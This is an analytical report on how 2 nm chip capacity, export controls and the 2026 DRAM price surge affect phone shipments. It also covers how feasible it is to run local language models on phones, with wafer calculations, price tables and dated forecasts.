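A 2 nm chip is faster than a 3 nm one or uses less power. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, reports that chip designers who switched to 2 nm in 2026 cared more about securing supply and avoiding the 3 nm process, which customers had booked most heavily.

Data centres account for much of the pressure on 3 nm capacity. According to Wallstreetcn, demand for AI has made Nvidia a bigger TSMC customer than Apple, but AI graphics processors don't use the newest node, so Apple remains the main customer for 2 nm. Apple has led the move to new nodes for years and would probably have switched to 2 nm anyway, so Liu's explanation fits Qualcomm and MediaTek better.

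Supply is also tight at 2 nm. Liu (2026), in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, suggests that phone chip companies may keep splitting their products between old and new nodes through 2027. Only selected high-end chips get the new node, so most buyers will not have a phone that uses it for some time.

### How many phones 100,000 wafers can supply

Wu Zihao, a consultant who has long tracked TSMC's capacity, told Wallstreetcn that the company has capacity for about 100,000 wafers at 2 nm this year.

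| Customer | 2 nm wafers, by Wu's estimate |
|---|---|
| Apple | about 70,000 |
| AMD | about 20,000 |
| Qualcomm | about 10,000 |
| MediaTek | a few thousand |

Wu did not specify whether these are wafers per month or per year, but a calculation from wafers to phones can narrow it down. A foundry makes chips on round silicon wafers 300 mm across and then cuts them apart. If each chip has an area of *A* square millimetres, a wafer holds roughly

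π × 150² ÷ *A* − π × 300 ÷ √(2*A*) chips.

The number of whole chips on a wafer is roughly the wafer's area divided by the chip's area, minus the incomplete chips at the edge. Apple's A20 Pro measures 98.8 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 715 − 67 = 648 of them. Wallstreetcn assumes that 85% work, which leaves about 550. The gaps between chips and the unusable rim of the wafer could lower this to about 520.

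Jeff Pu, an analyst at Haitong International, expected Apple to stock 78 million new phones in the second half of 2026, or 13 million a month. That would take about 24,000 to 25,000 wafers a month.

If Apple had 70,000 wafers for the year, it could make at most 39 million chips, half of what Pu expected it to need in six months. Wu's figures must therefore be monthly, and Wallstreetcn treats them that way.

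Another problem is that the monthly figure would leave Apple with 45,000 spare wafers a month, more than it is likely to need. Wallstreetcn assigns them to the M6, Apple's next computer chip. If the M6 is 50% larger than the A20 Pro, those wafers would yield about 16 million chips a month. IDC expects all PC makers to ship 255 million computers in 2026, or about 21 million a month (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*), and Apple sells only a small part of those.

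Apple therefore probably uses well under 70,000 2 nm wafers a month, unless it also needs many for other chips, such as those for the standard iPhone 18, due in early 2027. The 100,000 figure may also be the level TSMC reaches at the end of the year. Apple is almost certainly the largest customer, but its 70% share is a rough estimate.

The same formula gives the maximum number of new phones that could have 2 nm chips. MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro measures 134 square millimetres, so 5,000 wafers would yield about 2 million chips a month. If Qualcomm's chip is about that size, its 10,000 wafers would yield about 4 million. With Apple's 13 million, the total is 19 million a month. IDC counted about 85 million phones a month in the third quarter of 2026, so at most about 22% of new phones could have a 2 nm chip, even in the season when Apple and its rivals launch their best phones.

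The top of the phone chip market is narrow. MediaTek had 31% of the whole market in the second quarter, more than any other company, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Wallstreetcn. But most of its chips are for mid-range and cheap phones, so it needs very few 2 nm wafers.

### Export controls and Chinese chip designers

US-led export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to design their own 2 nm chips. TSMC and Samsung use gate-all-around transistors at 2 nm, and Wallstreetcn reports tight restrictions on the design software for these transistors and on the foundry services that produce them. A designer needs the software to turn a circuit into a layout that a foundry can manufacture, and needs the foundry to make the chip. A former strategy researcher at a phone maker told Wallstreetcn that Xiaomi "can use 3 nm at most".

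Wallstreetcn cites an unnamed source and doesn't identify the rules involved, so its report is weak evidence of exactly what they forbid. Xiaomi might also stay at 3 nm because a 2 nm chip could be unprofitable even without controls. It has shipped only a little over a million of its first XRING O1 phone chips, and Wallstreetcn estimates that a chip of this kind may need sales of about 10 million to benefit from scale.

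Under the controls on design, most Chinese phone brands can still buy finished 2 nm chips from Qualcomm or MediaTek, but they lose the chance to design a leading chip around their own software, as Apple does.

A 3 nm chip is not a severe handicap for local AI, because a 3 nm phone should generate text nearly as fast as a 2 nm phone with the same memory bandwidth, though it may use more power. Xiaomi's newer XRING O3 has AI circuits in its graphics processor that Xiaomi rates at 36 TOPS, in addition to 3.5 TOPS in its CPU. Xiaomi also increased the O3's transistor density by 5% by redesigning its basic circuit blocks and removing some of the empty space between them. TSMC advertises a density increase of up to 20% for the step from 3 nm to 2 nm.

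### Stacking one wafer on another

Huawei and Xiaomi are also trying to get more from older nodes by stacking chips. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a factory makes two complete wafers, lines them up so that small metal contacts on one meet those on the other, joins them and cuts the pair into two-layer chips.

Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026 in a folding phone, stacks the processor's logic circuits in two layers. Signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long route across the chip, and more transistors fit in the same area. But the transistors are no smaller, so they don't gain the energy savings of a new node. Heat from both layers also has to escape through one small chip.

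Xiaomi's 6 nm XRING O100 stacks logic on memory. This is relevant to language models because memory bandwidth limits how fast they generate text. Bonding logic and memory wafers together can provide many more and much shorter connections than the usual wiring between a phone's processor and its DRAM, which can increase bandwidth and reduce the energy used per bit.

The benefit depends on how much memory fits into the extra layer. As with an on-chip cache, a layer that holds a tenth of a dense model's weights avoids only a tenth of the reads from ordinary DRAM. Wallstreetcn gives no capacity or bandwidth for the O100, so it isn't clear whether the chip could hold a useful model.

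Bonding also uses more silicon, because each two-layer chip needs area on two wafers. It wastes more too, because the factory joins the wafers before it can discard the faulty chips. If 85% of the chips on each wafer work and the faults are independent, only 72% of the pairs will have two good layers.

### Why server memory takes up more factory capacity

Phone makers can use 3 nm chips when 2 nm wafers are short, but they have no such substitute for DRAM. Data centre operators also compete for capacity at the same DRAM factories.

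AI processors in data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips connected by vertical wires that delivers data very quickly. According to the American memory maker Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers. If phone memory needs about as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as DDR5, every 4 GB of HBM takes capacity that could have supplied the memory for a 12 GB phone.

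One reason is that the chips in the stack are larger, because their many connections take up space. Wccftech's *You Can Blame LPDDR5X For Smartphone Price Increases In 2026* puts them at 35 to 45% larger than comparable DRAM chips. The stack also sits on a base chip, which adds area. A single bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so if a factory loses 2% at each of 12 layers, only 78% of the stacks work.

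Those three factors together would explain a ratio of about 1.9. A loss of 5% per layer would raise it to about 2.8, so Micron's ratio is plausible if stacking is still difficult. Micron might also be comparing HBM with DDR5 from a denser manufacturing process.

S&P Global (2026) also gives a ratio of more than 3 to 1, but it summarises remarks about Micron's own business, so it isn't independent confirmation. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) also reports that HBM needs significantly more wafers but gives no figure. Micron expects the ratio to rise with each new generation of HBM.

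Data centres also need a lot of DRAM other than HBM. TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that HBM and ordinary server modules will together make up 51% of DRAM bits supplied in 2026. Their share of wafers must be higher, because HBM uses more wafer area per bit. For example, if HBM were a tenth of all bits and used three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, the two would take about 59% of the wafers.

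Some servers use the low-power type of DRAM found in phones. Micron offers a 192 GB module of this type that needs about a third as much power as ordinary server memory and holds as much DRAM as 16 iPhone 18 Pros.

### How memory moved from phones to servers

Micron's accounts show the shift at an early stage. Between September and November 2025, its division for phones and PCs sold fewer bits than in the previous quarter but earned 13% more revenue because prices rose. Its division for large cloud companies sold more bits, also at higher prices. The cloud division's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66%, compared with 54% for phones and PCs. That difference gives Micron a reason to supply cloud companies first when it can't meet all demand.

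TrendForce describes the same shift across the industry in *Mobile DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). The main memory makers are withdrawing from the market for older types of phone memory and moving capacity to servers, while other suppliers fill some of the gap. According to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), manufacturers are reserving their most advanced production for high-performance server memory.

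In December 2025, Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 than the year before. TrendForce forecast 10% more DRAM per phone and IDC forecast 14% fewer phones, which together imply that phones used about 5% less DRAM in total. Their share of the world's DRAM would then have fallen by about a fifth in one year. The exact figure is uncertain because it combines forecasts from three companies, but it is hard to dispute that the share fell.

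TrendForce puts the DRAM shortfall at only 1 to 2% of demand in 2026. Prices can rise steeply even when the shortfall is this small, because computers and phones can't work without memory and buyers would rather pay more than stop production. Fear of future shortages adds to demand. By summer, phone makers held 12 to 14 weeks of memory in stock, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). Evertiq reports that PC makers were still buying aggressively in the autumn because they expected supply to be tight in 2027.

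High memory prices seem to have hurt phone makers more than a physical shortage did, because too few customers would pay for the more expensive phones. In May, TrendForce warned that some makers might not be able to use all the memory they had agreed to buy, since high prices were forcing them to make fewer phones.

### Memory prices in 2026

Memory makers and large customers agree on contract prices, usually every quarter. The table gives TrendForce's estimates. These don't all cover the same kind of DRAM, so they can't be read as an exact price history for phone memory.

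| Quarter | Type of memory | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | DRAM in general | up 53–58% |
| January to March 2026 | DRAM in general | up more than 60% (forecast) |
| April to June 2026 | LPDDR5X, for newer phones | up 78–83% |
| April to June 2026 | LPDDR4X, for older and cheaper phones | up at least 70–75% |
| July to September 2026 | Phone DRAM | up 8–13% |
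| October to December 2026 | DRAM other than HBM | up 10–15% (forecast) |

The figures in the first two rows come from I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*, which says the biggest previous quarterly increases were about 35%. The increases in three consecutive quarters far exceeded that.

Together, the increases up to September make memory about 4.9 times as expensive as a year earlier. Other estimates are similar. TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026) puts the cost of memory in a 256 GB iPhone Pro at nearly 400% above the previous year's, or almost five times as much. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts the increase for phone makers at about 350%, which makes memory 4.5 times as expensive.

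Production costs can't explain such an increase, and most of the extra money goes to memory makers as profit. Micron's overall gross margin was already 56.8% in autumn 2025, and the company forecast 81% for a quarter in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global.

Prices rose even more steeply for some of the products cloud companies buy. TrendForce estimates that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and will rise about another 270% in 2026, to about six times their mid-2025 level. Cloud companies kept buying, and TrendForce expects their total investment to grow 98% in 2026, with memory accounting for 47% of it. If both estimates are right, these companies will spend almost as much on memory in 2026 as they invested in everything in 2025.

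Much of that money pays for higher prices rather than more memory. TrendForce (2026) forecasts that DRAM revenue will grow 303% in 2026, to $618.7 billion. If the number of bits rises by 20%, the average price per bit must rise to about 3.4 times its 2025 level. At the start of the year, TrendForce had forecast revenue growth of only 144%, so even specialists underestimated the price increase.

### What memory adds to the cost of a phone

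Memory used to be a fairly small part of the cost of a phone. In TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026), memory (DRAM and flash) rises from about 10% to 34% of the cost of parts in a 256 GB iPhone Pro in a year. "BOM" stands for bill of materials, the list of parts in a product.

Suppose the parts of last year's phone cost $100, including $10 for memory. If memory becomes 4.9 times as expensive and nothing else changes, the total rises to $139, and memory makes up 35% of it. This 39% increase is consistent with TrendForce's estimate of 38%, though the underlying figures all come from TrendForce and not from Apple's accounts.

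Apple can absorb some of the increase because it earns a lot on each phone. TrendForce expected the new iPhones to cost 10 to 20% more, and the $100 increase on the iPhone 18 Pro is near the bottom of that range. Companies that sell cheap phones have thin margins, and TrendForce expected many of them to raise prices substantially or drop models that lose money.

Memory is a large part of the cost of other phones too. Saleem, in *Memory Costs Now Make Up Nearly Half Of A Given Smartphone’s BOM*, quotes TrendForce's estimate that memory's share of the cost of a phone's parts has risen from 10–15% to 30–40%. In the first quarter of 2026, 8 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of flash together cost almost three times as much as a year earlier.

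The price of memory also changes the case for local AI. A phone maker that wants to run a larger model has to put extra DRAM in every phone it sells, including phones whose owners never use it, whereas many users can share a server's memory. A few spare gigabytes were an easy selling point when DRAM was cheap, but they now take up money that could go to the camera, the screen or profit.

### Phone and PC shipments

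The effect on sales took time to appear. The table separates IDC's counts from its forecasts of December 2026.

| Period | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | 289.7 million phones, down 4.1% from a year earlier | Preliminary count |
| July to September 2026 | 255.3 million phones, down 22.0% | Preliminary count |
| 2026 | 1.09 billion phones, down 14.0% | Forecast |
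| 2026 | 255 million PCs, down 13.9% | Forecast |
| 2026 | Average phone price up 28.7% | Forecast |
| 2027 | 180 million phones under $200, against 533 million in 2025 | Forecast for 2027, IDC's own figure for 2025 |

The third-quarter fall was the largest IDC has recorded for any quarter. IDC attributes it mainly to memory costs, but says other parts have also become more expensive. Wallstreetcn reports that 2 nm wafer prices rose too, and that Qualcomm raised its prices from 1 September.

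Analysts had trouble predicting smartphone shipments in 2026. In August, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) lowered its forecast from the 13.9% decline predicted in the spring to a 16.7% decline. In the same month, TrendForce's *Smartphone Market Bulletin* (2026) raised its estimate of phone production, because it had overestimated the effect of memory costs and because people were buying early to avoid price increases. By December, IDC was forecasting a 14.0% decline. The 2026 figures may understate the damage, since people who bought early are less likely to need a phone in 2027.

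Shipments of phone processors may have fallen more than shipments of phones. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, reports a larger drop for processors than IDC expects for finished phones. Phone makers may have used up processors they already had in stock, or the two estimates may differ in method.

Shipments of cheap phones have fallen most. IDC found that shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. It expects phones under $200 to drop from 42% of the market in 2025 to 19% in 2027. It had previously forecast shipments of 285 million of these phones in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

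By subtraction, IDC's figures imply that sales of phones priced at $200 or more would rise from about 734 million in 2025 to 773 million in 2027. This doesn't necessarily mean that more people would get better phones, because a phone that cost $180 in 2025 and $220 in 2027 would move into the higher group without any improvement.

IDC's figures imply an average phone price of about $455 in 2025 and give $682 for 2027, an increase of 50%. Some of this increase comes from the disappearance of cheap phones. If phones under $200 sold for $130 on average in 2025 and no individual phone changed in price, the change in the mix would still raise the average by about 29%. A typical buyer therefore faces a smaller increase than the average suggests, while someone looking for a $100 phone may not find one.

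### Average memory per phone

TrendForce forecast in May that the average amount of DRAM in a new phone would rise 10% in 2026, to 8.5 GB.

The average rose because companies made fewer low-end phones and stopped making those with the least memory, as TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 2Q26* explains. TrendForce also reports that 16 GB was becoming less common in high-end phones and that mid-range phones were going back to 8 GB, so the increase doesn't mean that phones of a given kind got more memory.

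Suppose a market has 100 phones: 40 with 4 GB, 35 with 8 GB and 25 with 12 GB. The average is 7.4 GB. If half of the 4 GB phones disappear, the average rises 11% to 8.25 GB, even though nobody has a phone with more memory than before.

Before the shortage, memory in expensive phones was growing quickly. Micron reported that 59% of flagship phones shipped in the third quarter of 2025 had 12 GB, more than twice the share of a year earlier. The iPhone 17 Pro moved from 8 to 12 GB that autumn, but its successor stayed at 12. Memory probably stopped growing in the most expensive phones and fell in some mid-range ones. Records of memory by phone price would test this better than a forecast of average memory per phone.

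Flash storage followed a similar pattern. TrendForce's *Tight Supply of Low-Capacity NAND Flash and AI Upgrades* (2026) forecast that the average phone's storage would grow 4.8%, partly because memory makers were ending production of low-capacity flash chips and partly because leading brands wanted more storage for AI in their best phones. However, Evertiq reported that manufacturers of mainstream PCs were reducing drive capacity to save money. That leaves less room for large models, including those that run partly from storage.

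### Who still gets a device that can run a model

Apple's customers have been much less affected than other buyers. In August, IDC expected iPhone shipments to fall by only 1.3% in 2026 and Android shipments by 24.3%. In December, it revised the expected Android decline to 21.4%. Apple and Samsung both gained market share in the third quarter, which IDC attributes partly to their many expensive models. IDC also says interest-free payment plans make high prices easier to manage in countries such as the United States and Britain. IDC expected sales in emerging markets to fall by more than 20%.

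Huawei is an exception to the general decline outside Apple. IDC expected shipments of phones with Huawei's HarmonyOS system to nearly triple to 51 million in 2026, because the company held back on price increases while its rivals in China raised prices. Other Chinese brands depend more on cheap phones. *Memory price surge clouds peak season* (Wang, 2026) reports a forecast that total shipments by Chinese brands would fall by more than 35% in the last quarter of the year.

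Most of the phones lost to the shortage could not have run a useful language model. A phone with 4 GB of DRAM has little room for one, even at 2 bits per weight. The number of capable phones sold may not have fallen much, and may even have risen, so the shortage has not necessarily taken local AI away from hundreds of millions of people.

The more important loss is probably the phones with more memory that people would otherwise have bought next. If memory had stayed cheap, 12 GB might have spread from expensive phones to mid-range ones within a few years, as earlier improvements did. Now a buyer with a limited budget gets 8 GB or less, or keeps an old phone. IDC reports that many people are already replacing their phones less often. New AI models that need 12 GB, such as Apple's largest on-device model, will therefore mainly reach people who can afford an expensive phone.

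Buyers still have cheaper ways to get enough memory. TrendForce expects some to turn to used phones, and a used high-end phone can have more DRAM than a new one at the same price. Gangwar reports that some laptops with 16 GB of memory were on sale for under $500 at the end of 2026, although IDC warned that this might be the last holiday season for such prices.

Phone makers have another way to offer AI without paying for more DRAM. According to TrendForce, they are working with app developers to reduce memory use and moving more services to the cloud. A feature that runs on a server can work on a phone with only 4 GB of memory. But if many companies move services to the cloud, data centres will need even more memory, which would add to the demand that made it expensive for phones.

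## What roadmaps and forecasts predict

How long the memory shortage holds back local AI depends on prices, new hardware and how quickly developers can get the same quality from smaller models. Analysts and developers have made predictions with specific dates about all three, and one from 2023 is old enough to check.

### A forecast from 2023

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Patel and Wisdom (2023) wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *On Device AI* that models on the scale of GPT-4 or Google's PaLM "could never hope to run on laptops and smartphones", even after five more years of hardware progress. They expected 3 and 2 nm chips to provide enough computing power but saw memory as the obstacle.

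They calculated that an iPhone 14 could run a model with at most about 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, if it had to generate 8.33 tokens per second while other work took half of its memory bandwidth. The same calculation for the iPhone 18 Pro gives about 14 billion, so four years of new hardware have raised the limit about 3.4-fold.

The claim about size still holds for dense models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but PaLM had 540 billion parameters, which would take up about 290 GB at 4 bits, more than twice the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro. A laptop with enough memory but the same memory bandwidth as the MacBook would still generate only about two tokens per second.

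The claim failed for mixtures of experts in about three years. DeepInfer-Mac runs a model with 748.5 billion parameters on a MacBook Air, and Krause's system runs one with 177 billion on an iPhone. Both read experts from flash storage, which Patel and Wisdom had ruled out as far too slow because they assumed that every token needs every weight. Such large models can still be slow to use, though. kyuz0's *GLM 5.2 on Dual Strix Halo (256GB)* describes running GLM 5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, on two small desktop computers with 256 GB of memory between them. One reader was impressed that it worked at all, but found it very slow.

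Whether a small model can match GPT-4's abilities is a separate question, and Patel and Wisdom did not predict that none would. They called small models' progress towards the performance of older large ones one of the most important recent developments in AI. By August 2025, Tencent's phone-sized Hunyuan-4B had scored higher than GPT-4 on GPQA-Diamond, although it almost certainly stores far fewer facts.

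### Faster memory for phones

Several kinds of memory could raise the limit on how fast a model can generate text. The table gives this limit for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. It is about 18 tokens per second on a phone with ordinary LPDDR5X and 27 on the iPhone 18 Pro.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Expected in phones | Maximum tokens per second | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR6 | 100–150 GB/s | Late 2026 at the earliest, more widely by 2028 | 23–35 | Heat |
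| Low-latency wide DRAM (LLW) | 128 GB/s | Second half of 2027, by rumour | 30 | Cost of a custom part |
| Low-power wide DRAM (LPW) | About 200 GB/s | 2028 | 47 | Heat and packaging |
| High-bandwidth memory for phones (mobile HBM) | 400–800 GB/s | 2027 by rumour, probably later | 93–186 | Height, heat and cost |

Most of these figures come from a 2025 analysis by ABI Research, a technology market research firm. It gives the bandwidths in gigabits, but they only make sense as gigabytes. The 128 GB per second for LLW is Samsung's figure, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung develops low-latency, low-power DRAM with performance that allegedly eclipses DDR5*.

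The arrival of LPDDR6, the successor to today's phone memory, is the safest prediction because all three big memory makers back it. It would be a modest speed increase for Apple, whose newest phone already moves 115.2 GB per second. Moving 150 GB per second at 3.7 picojoules per bit takes 4.4 watts, which is about as much heat as a large phone can comfortably shed. ABI Research expects LPDDR6 to use less energy per bit, which phones will need to sustain its full speed.

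Wide memory uses many more data lines, so each can run more slowly. According to heise's *Mobile HBM*, the industry published standards for such memory more than ten years ago, and the PlayStation Vita games console used it. heise also says that the names LLW, LPW and mobile HBM overlap, so two announcements may describe the same product.

The evidence for LPW is better than the evidence for LLW, the other wide design. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Teams Up with Apple for Next-Gen LPW DRAM* (2025) reports that Samsung expects to mass-produce LPW from 2028 and that Apple is one of its partners. The claim that Xiaomi and Huawei will use LLW in 2027 comes from one anonymous account on the Chinese site Weibo. Sohail notes in *Low Latency Wide DRAM Adopts HBM’s Integrated Design To Enable On-Device AI* that the account promises 1.5 times the performance at half the power without naming a baseline.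 If the baseline is ordinary LPDDR5X, LLW would reach about 115 GB per second, which the iPhone 18 Pro has already reached.

Mobile HBM would be a much bigger jump. It stacks memory chips, which makes it thicker, and costs four to six times as much as ordinary phone memory. At 400 GB per second, moving the data would take about 12 watts. A phone couldn't sustain that for hours of agent work, but it could for short answers, such as a 200-token summary that would take about two seconds. Phones also compete with data centres for HBM, and TrendForce reports that some observers expect delays because Samsung may not be able to spare the resources.

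The next process node matters less. TSMC's 1.6 nm node, called A16 (not Apple's chip of the same name), should enter mass production in late 2026. According to Android Central's *2nm chips who?*, it is about 10% faster or 15% more efficient than 2 nm, but TSMC is aiming it at AI and high-performance computing. It supplies power through the back of the chip, which adds a cost that phone makers have less reason to pay. With 10% faster arithmetic, a model would read a 1,000-token email in 0.36 seconds instead of 0.4, but would write no faster.

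### When memory prices could fall

Faster memory will reach few people if phone makers can't afford it. Forecasters agree that memory prices will stop rising during 2027 or soon after, but disagree about when they will fall. The table shows TrendForce's and Counterpoint's forecasts for contract prices of DRAM other than HBM.

| Period | TrendForce, main scenario | TrendForce, weaker demand | Counterpoint |
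|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | up 5–10% | | smaller increases |
| April to June 2027 | up 3–8% | | prices stabilise around mid-year |
| July to September 2027 | up 0–5% | | |
| October to December 2027 | up 0–5% | prices start to fall | |
| 2028 | prices fall from the first quarter | prices fall faster | |

EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's quarterly ranges and Counterpoint's view. Compounded, those ranges would leave prices at the end of 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year earlier. The 2028 scenarios come from an update nine days later, which すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) describes in detail.

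TrendForce expects relief in 2028 because supply keeps growing while server shipments slow. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, says plants that open in 2027 will not add much output until 2028. In the weaker scenario, server makers also run down their stocks, and smaller AI cloud companies cut investment or merge. TrendForce says possible triggers include a change in how Nvidia finances those companies and new US export rules that limit advanced chips for data centres serving Chinese firms.

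These forecasts change quickly. At the end of July, TrendForce still expected prices to keep climbing through 2027. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's new view with that of the memory makers, who expect a much longer shortage. The makers know their own factories best, but they benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and the market to keep growing until a possible pullback in 2029, according to *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026).

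In the most likely scenario forecast by Jeff Pu, now at GF Securities, DRAM peaks at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and drops to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. Those prices are for memory modules, so they are only a rough guide to phones. At those prices, raising a phone from 12 to 24 GB would cost $192 in 2027 and $96 in 2028.

Flash should get cheaper sooner than RAM. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects flash contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027. Cheaper flash favours designs such as Apple's, which keep most of a model in flash.

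### How long until a phone matches today's laptop?

Suppose the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every *h* months. If a score now takes more parameters than a phone can hold, the wait is

*h* × log₂(parameters needed now ÷ parameters that fit).

Doubling the memory available to the model removes one halving, so it brings the score forward by *h* months.

In May 2026, Qwen3.6 27B scored almost as high as the best model for a 128 GB laptop. A 12 GB phone can hold about 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, so matching that score on the phone requires 1.75 halvings from 27 billion. If memory also doubles every *m* months, the wait becomes 1.75 ÷ (1/*h* + 1/*m*). The table counts months from May 2026.

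| Halving time *h* | Memory stays at 12 GB | Memory doubles every 5 years | Memory doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 11 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 21 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 42 months | 30 months | 23 months |

Memory in Apple's Pro phones doubled in the five years to 2025, so the middle column continues the pace from before the shortage. The result depends mostly on the halving time. With a halving time of 6 months, losing all memory growth delays the result by one month, while lengthening the halving time to 12 months delays it by ten. The shortage therefore causes a serious delay only if progress in models slows down.

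The fastest rate in the table comes from the published version of the densing law, which covers 51 models. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model should have matched Qwen3.6 27B in November 2026.

Ahmad Osman, who runs the local-AI company Osmantic, says in a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), that models with 27 billion parameters overtook Llama 3 405B in about 21 months, though he doesn't name a test that shows this. The claim suggests a somewhat slower pace, with model size halving every 5.4 months.

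A single comparison can be very misleading. Qwen3.6 27B also beat Alibaba's own 397-billion-parameter model on some coding tests two to three months after the larger model came out. That result alone would imply that the number of parameters needed for the same performance halved about every three weeks. But the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion parameters per token, and it still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

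The table shows smooth growth, but phone memory could also increase in one large step. If the operating system and other apps keep needing about 6 GB, a 24 GB phone has 18 GB left, enough to run Qwen3.6 27B itself. With the iPhone 18 Pro's bandwidth, the model could write up to about 8 tokens per second. Some Android phones already have 24 GB, so they can run it now. For other phones, that depends on whether makers will pay for another 12 GB.

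### What could make the projection wrong

The projection is least reliable for factual knowledge. Li's estimate for recall is about a thirteenth of the densing law's rate, so the number of parameters needed for a given level of recall would halve in almost four years, though there may be no improvement at all. Even at the estimated rate, a 12 GB phone would need more than six years to match the 27-billion-parameter model's recall. If memory doubled every five years, it would need less than four years. The memory shortage therefore makes a large difference for knowledge, unlike for reasoning. Keeping a larger model in flash, as Krause does, is one way to work within the memory limit.

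Agents need more memory for the text they work on. Alderson found in *Why on device agentic AI can't keep up* that Apple and Google limit their phone models to about 4,000 tokens of context, and that descriptions of an agent's tools alone may fill that. With Llama 3 8B's design, the cache for a context of 32,768 tokens takes up 4.3 GB, as much as the model's weights. That leaves room for only about 2 billion parameters in the space assumed for the projection. The phone would then need two more halvings, which would take an extra year if *h* is 6 months. Storing the cache at 8 bits would avoid most of that delay.

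The formula also doesn't account for the long answers that small reasoning models need to achieve some of their scores. Even with LPW memory, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about seven minutes to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

Tuning models for benchmarks could make the measured halving time, *h*, shorter than the true one. If tuning accounts for half of the measured progress, the true halving time is 7 months instead of 3.5, and the wait on a 12 GB phone doubles to about a year. Private tests would show how much of the progress comes from tuning.

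Finally, the projection assumes that companies keep releasing new open-weight models. If they stopped, people could still run and retrain the models they had already downloaded, but further progress would depend on that retraining and on more memory. Apple and Google could still improve their built-in models, though. Osman thinks companies will keep releasing open models only if they get money from businesses that buy their own hardware.

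### Predictions with dates

Osman's main forecast is that one RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory, will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 in about 18 months, or by late 2027. That model would be smaller than GLM 5.2, which will never fit in 32 GB.

The card can hold about 40 billion parameters, so for the forecast to hold, the size needed to match GLM 5.2's 744 billion must halve 4.2 times in 18 months, or once every 4.3 months. At the densing law's rate this would take only 15 months, which may be why Osman calls the forecast conservative. The required pace is slower if GLM 5.2's total parameter count overstates its ability. A common rule of thumb equates a mixture of experts with a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameters. GLM 5.2 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so it would count as about 172 billion, and a halving time of 8.5 months would be enough.

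That makes the forecast plausible for coding and reasoning. It is very unlikely to come true for factual recall, because a 40-billion-parameter model has only about a nineteenth as many parameters as GLM 5.2 for storing facts. Osman, who sells software for running models locally, has not said which test would show whether the forecast came true. Osman says an earlier prediction, that a single workstation card would match Claude Opus 4.5, came true within months, but cites no benchmark.

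Research groups have mostly published trends, such as the densing law and Epoch AI's lag, which other people extend into the future. ABI Research, however, projected in 2025 that more than 95% of smartphones would support generative AI on the device by 2030. That projection predates the worst of the shortage, and a phone could count toward the figure with a very small model that does little more than suggest replies.

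| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Patel and Wisdom: no model of GPT-4's or PaLM's size on a laptop or phone by May 2028 | Already refuted for mixtures of experts. For dense models, one with 540 billion parameters writing at reading speed on a laptop |
| Samsung: LPW memory in mass production from 2028 | No mass production by the end of 2028 |
| TrendForce's main scenario: DRAM prices fall from early 2028 | A general price fall before 2028, or rising contract prices in its first quarter |
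| Counterpoint: DRAM prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Another large increase in the second half of 2027 |
| Pu: DRAM falls to $8 per gigabyte in 2028 | Prices well above $8 throughout 2028 |
| Sigmaintell: the DRAM shortage eases in 2027, with a possible pullback in 2029 | A shortage as severe at the end of 2027 as in 2026. Growth in 2029 would not refute a "possible" pullback |
| Densing law, extended: an 8-billion-parameter model matches Qwen3.6 27B by November 2026 | No such model by early 2027 on tests that developers could not train for |
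| Osman: a 32 GB card matches GLM 5.2 by late 2027 | No model that fits on the card matches it on private coding and agent tests by the end of 2027 |
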